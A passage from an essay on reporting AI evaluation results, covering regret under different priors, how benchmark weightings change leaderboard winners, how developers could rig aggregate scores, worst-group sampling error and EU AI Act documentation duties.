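| Expected regret, uniform prior | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.153 |
| Maximal regret, all weightings | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Weighting where it occurs | Caution only | Helpfulness only | Either of these |
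| Lowest expected regret if the helpfulness-minded share is | Above 58% | Below 42% | 42% to 58% |

A does best under the manager's prior, B under the advocate's and M under the uniform prior. An evaluator who published only one of these rows would in effect be choosing the winner. Naming the priors shows readers whose estimate leads to which result. Readers who have only a rough idea of the share can use the break-even priors in the last row. If the evaluator trusts only a range of priors, she can also report each assistant's largest expected regret over that range.

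An evaluation should state which preferences produce the maximal regret, so that readers can judge whether it matters to them. A hospital that has never had a patient who cares only about caution can ignore A's 0.80 and look at the 0.64 for caution-minded patients. The evaluation should also report the scores for each objective, so that anyone can recalculate the regrets if a better assistant comes out.

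The evaluator should also name the exact versions she tested. Srivastava recommends listing the model, prompts, tools and data behind each result, so that when one of them changes, readers can tell which results need retesting.

Many readers would reasonably prefer one number, because a manager with 30 assistants to consider can't study 30 columns. Newspapers will also publish rankings whatever the evaluator does. If she provides only the scores, someone will probably average them, which weights them equally and puts M first. It is better for her to choose a headline that suits a stated use. For instance, she could give a manager enough to act on by writing that A has the lowest average regret where more than 58% of patients are helpfulness-minded, and that M is never more than 0.35 below the best of the three for anyone.

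She can also shorten the table by removing any assistant that another one beats on every objective.

A longer report makes selective quotation easier. A's developer can truthfully advertise the 0.064, and M's developer the 0.35. The evaluator can limit this by announcing the headline measure and the prior before testing.

### How often the weights decide the winner

If the same system won under every reasonable weighting, a single number would be enough. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) tested this on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, where Hugging Face ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 sets of benchmark weights from Dirichlet distributions with different values of α and counted how often the top model out of 4,576 changed.

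| α | Typical weights | Draws in which the top model changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Close to equal | 12% |
| 5 | Moderately unequal | 19% |
| 1 | All weightings equally likely | 38% |
| 0.1 | Mostly on one or two benchmarks | 63% |

Twenty-three models reached first place with α = 1. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics benchmark.

Equal weights also counted some skills twice. The benchmarks BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Sha and Zhao estimate that the six scores varied like about 1.7 independent ones, where 1 means that all the benchmarks rank models the same way and 6 means that they are unrelated. When they removed MMLU-Pro, the leader fell to fourth place, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten.

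These figures show how often first place changes, but not how much a user would lose by keeping the old leader. M wins under equal weights but loses first place for 87.5% of uniformly drawn weightings, with an average regret of 0.153. On a leaderboard with thousands of models, many of them close variants, a new leader may be barely better than the old one, and regret would show how much better it is.

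Sha and Zhao also prove a limit on what any combined score can represent. Suppose two benchmark scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each score, so its correlation with each is

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2)

Among 188 mostly well-known models, scores on MATH and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a correlation of −0.64, so no combined score could correlate above 0.42 with both. Giving one benchmark more weight than the other would raise the combined score's correlation with that benchmark and lower its correlation with the other. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the two benchmarks was about +0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87. Whether one number can represent two objectives therefore depends partly on which systems the evaluator compares.

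A plot can show how the winning model depends on the weights. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a triangle in which each point is a possible weighting of three kinds of image task: natural photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and structured tasks such as judging which way an object faces. The colour of each point shows which model wins under that weighting, and grey means the top two models are too close to separate.

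One model, called Rotation, was sixth overall, with an average accuracy of 60.4% compared with the leader's 68.0%. But it won the region where structured tasks had most of the weight. A buyer who needed a model for that work could see this at once. (Longjohn and colleagues didn't have the models' individual answers, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies.)

For our two objectives, the plot is a line on which M wins only in the narrow band around equal weights. The plot doesn't show the winner's margin or how many people hold each weighting, so a large coloured area may represent hardly anyone. With more than three objectives, the evaluator would also have to draw several plots or combine some objectives.

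The choice of test questions can affect a model's ranking as much as the weights given to different mistakes. Half of the 15,000 questions in UtilityBench have answers, and the other half call for a refusal because they are misleading or incomplete. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on the answerable questions but 19th across both halves, with 69% of its responses correct. It came 14th on their measure of utility, which weights mistakes by how serious they are. Its fall from first place therefore came from including questions that call for a refusal, and weighting the mistakes moved it up five places.

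### How easily a developer can rig each score

A developer can raise a model's rank by training it on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a given model on to bring it to the top.

If the leaderboard uses the mean score, the way to catch the leader by improving on the fewest tasks is to start with those where the model has the most to gain and continue until the total gain covers its deficit. For example, a model that is 0.05 behind the leader on average over 57 tasks needs 2.85 points in total. If it can gain 0.4 on each of its weakest tasks, eight tasks are enough.

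*Mean win rate* makes this harder. It is the share of models that a model equals or beats on each task, averaged over tasks, so a huge improvement on one task counts for no more than narrowly beating everyone there. Gordienko and colleagues also tested the median score and *pairwise majority*, under which the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model:

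| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BBH (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that the model gets a perfect score on every task it trains on and doesn't get worse at anything else, so rigging would probably take more tasks in practice. Mean win rate has its own drawback, because it depends on which models are compared. This was one reason HELM, a large public evaluation project, used mean scores instead in a 2025 leaderboard.

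Gordienko and colleagues don't consider maximal regret, but it can be very easy to rig. Imagine that every model scores about 0.6 on the hardest task. The leader is never more than 0.05 behind the best score on any task, and a rival is up to 0.20 behind on several. The rival's developer trains it on the hardest task until it scores 1. Every other model now has a regret of about 0.4 on that task, while the rival's largest regret is still 0.20, so the rival takes first place after cheating on a single task. If the evaluator fixes the best attainable scores before the test, the rival must instead catch up on every task where it was more than 0.05 behind.

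### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Sampling error can make a system's worst case look worse than it is. Suppose an assistant has a true score of 0.80 for each of 20 groups, and testers ask 64 pass-or-fail questions per group. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.05. On average, the lowest of the 20 estimates falls about 1.87 standard errors below the true score, so the worst group appears to score about 0.71. This gap of 0.09 would be 0.06 with five groups and 0.13 with 100. Developers who test more groups therefore tend to look worse, even if their systems are equally good.

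Estimating regret adds another error, because the evaluator measures regret from the system that appears best, and that system's estimate is usually too high. If ten systems serve a group equally well, the highest estimate is about 0.08 too high, so the average system appears to have a regret of 0.08 when its true regret is zero. This error adds the same amount to every system's regret for that group, so it doesn't affect a ranking by expected regret. But it can change which group appears to lose most, and so affect a ranking by maximal regret.

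The most direct remedy is a larger test. Using 256 questions per group instead of 64 reduces the gap for the worst group from 0.09 to about 0.05.

The evaluator can also split the questions, using half to find the worst group and the other half to score it. In the example, that group scores 0.80 on average in the second half, because its bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over. But the score now uses only 32 questions, so its standard error rises to 0.07. And when groups do differ, the evaluator may pick the wrong one from the first half, which would make the system's worst case look better than it is.

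If she can't collect more data, she should at least publish wider intervals. When Longjohn and colleagues compare models, they use the Bonferroni correction, which accounts for the number of comparisons. With 20 groups, the correction extends each interval about three standard errors either side of the estimate instead of two. The interval for the apparent worst group then runs from about 0.56 to 0.86, which includes the true score of 0.80.

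The evaluator could also use a hierarchical model, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly when that group's data are noisy. If the 20 estimates differ no more than chance would predict, nearly all of the apparent gap disappears. But the model also makes a small group with a real problem look more like the average, so the evaluator should publish the unadjusted score as well.

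The results of a hierarchical model can also depend heavily on its assumptions. Longjohn and colleagues compare two simulated models that get identical results on two large tasks. On a third task with 200 questions, the better model answers 115 correctly and the other 100. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions, doesn't show a clear difference between the two, but the hierarchical model correctly identifies the better one. However, Longjohn and colleagues had given it a prior that already put the better model's accuracy at 52.5% and the other's at 50%. With a prior of 50% for both, it wouldn't have shown a clear difference either.

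### What documentation and law ask for

Some model documentation already gives results by group. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents that report a model's results separately for different groups of people.

The EU's AI Act will require some reporting of this kind for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must give the organisations that deploy a system instructions that state its accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and any known circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also cover performance for the specific people or groups the system is intended for, but only "when appropriate". The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires technical documentation, which is mainly for regulators, to include accuracy for specific groups as well as overall accuracy.

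These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. They will start on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The date for standalone systems was originally 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

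A provider could follow Article 13 and still leave out much of the table for A, B and M. The article doesn't specify which groups to test, and it covers a system's own performance without comparing it to other systems. If A's provider reported a score of 0.28 for caution-minded patients, a hospital would know that A served them badly, but not that B would score 0.92. Providers have little reason to publish their rivals' results, so a buyer or an independent evaluator would have to combine several providers' documents. That works only if the providers used the same tests and groups.

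Reporting results by group also requires testing each group. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Of these, 93 had no assessment across several sites, including 54 high-risk devices. A hospital whose patients differ from those at the test site can't tell from a single-site evaluation how well the device would serve them.
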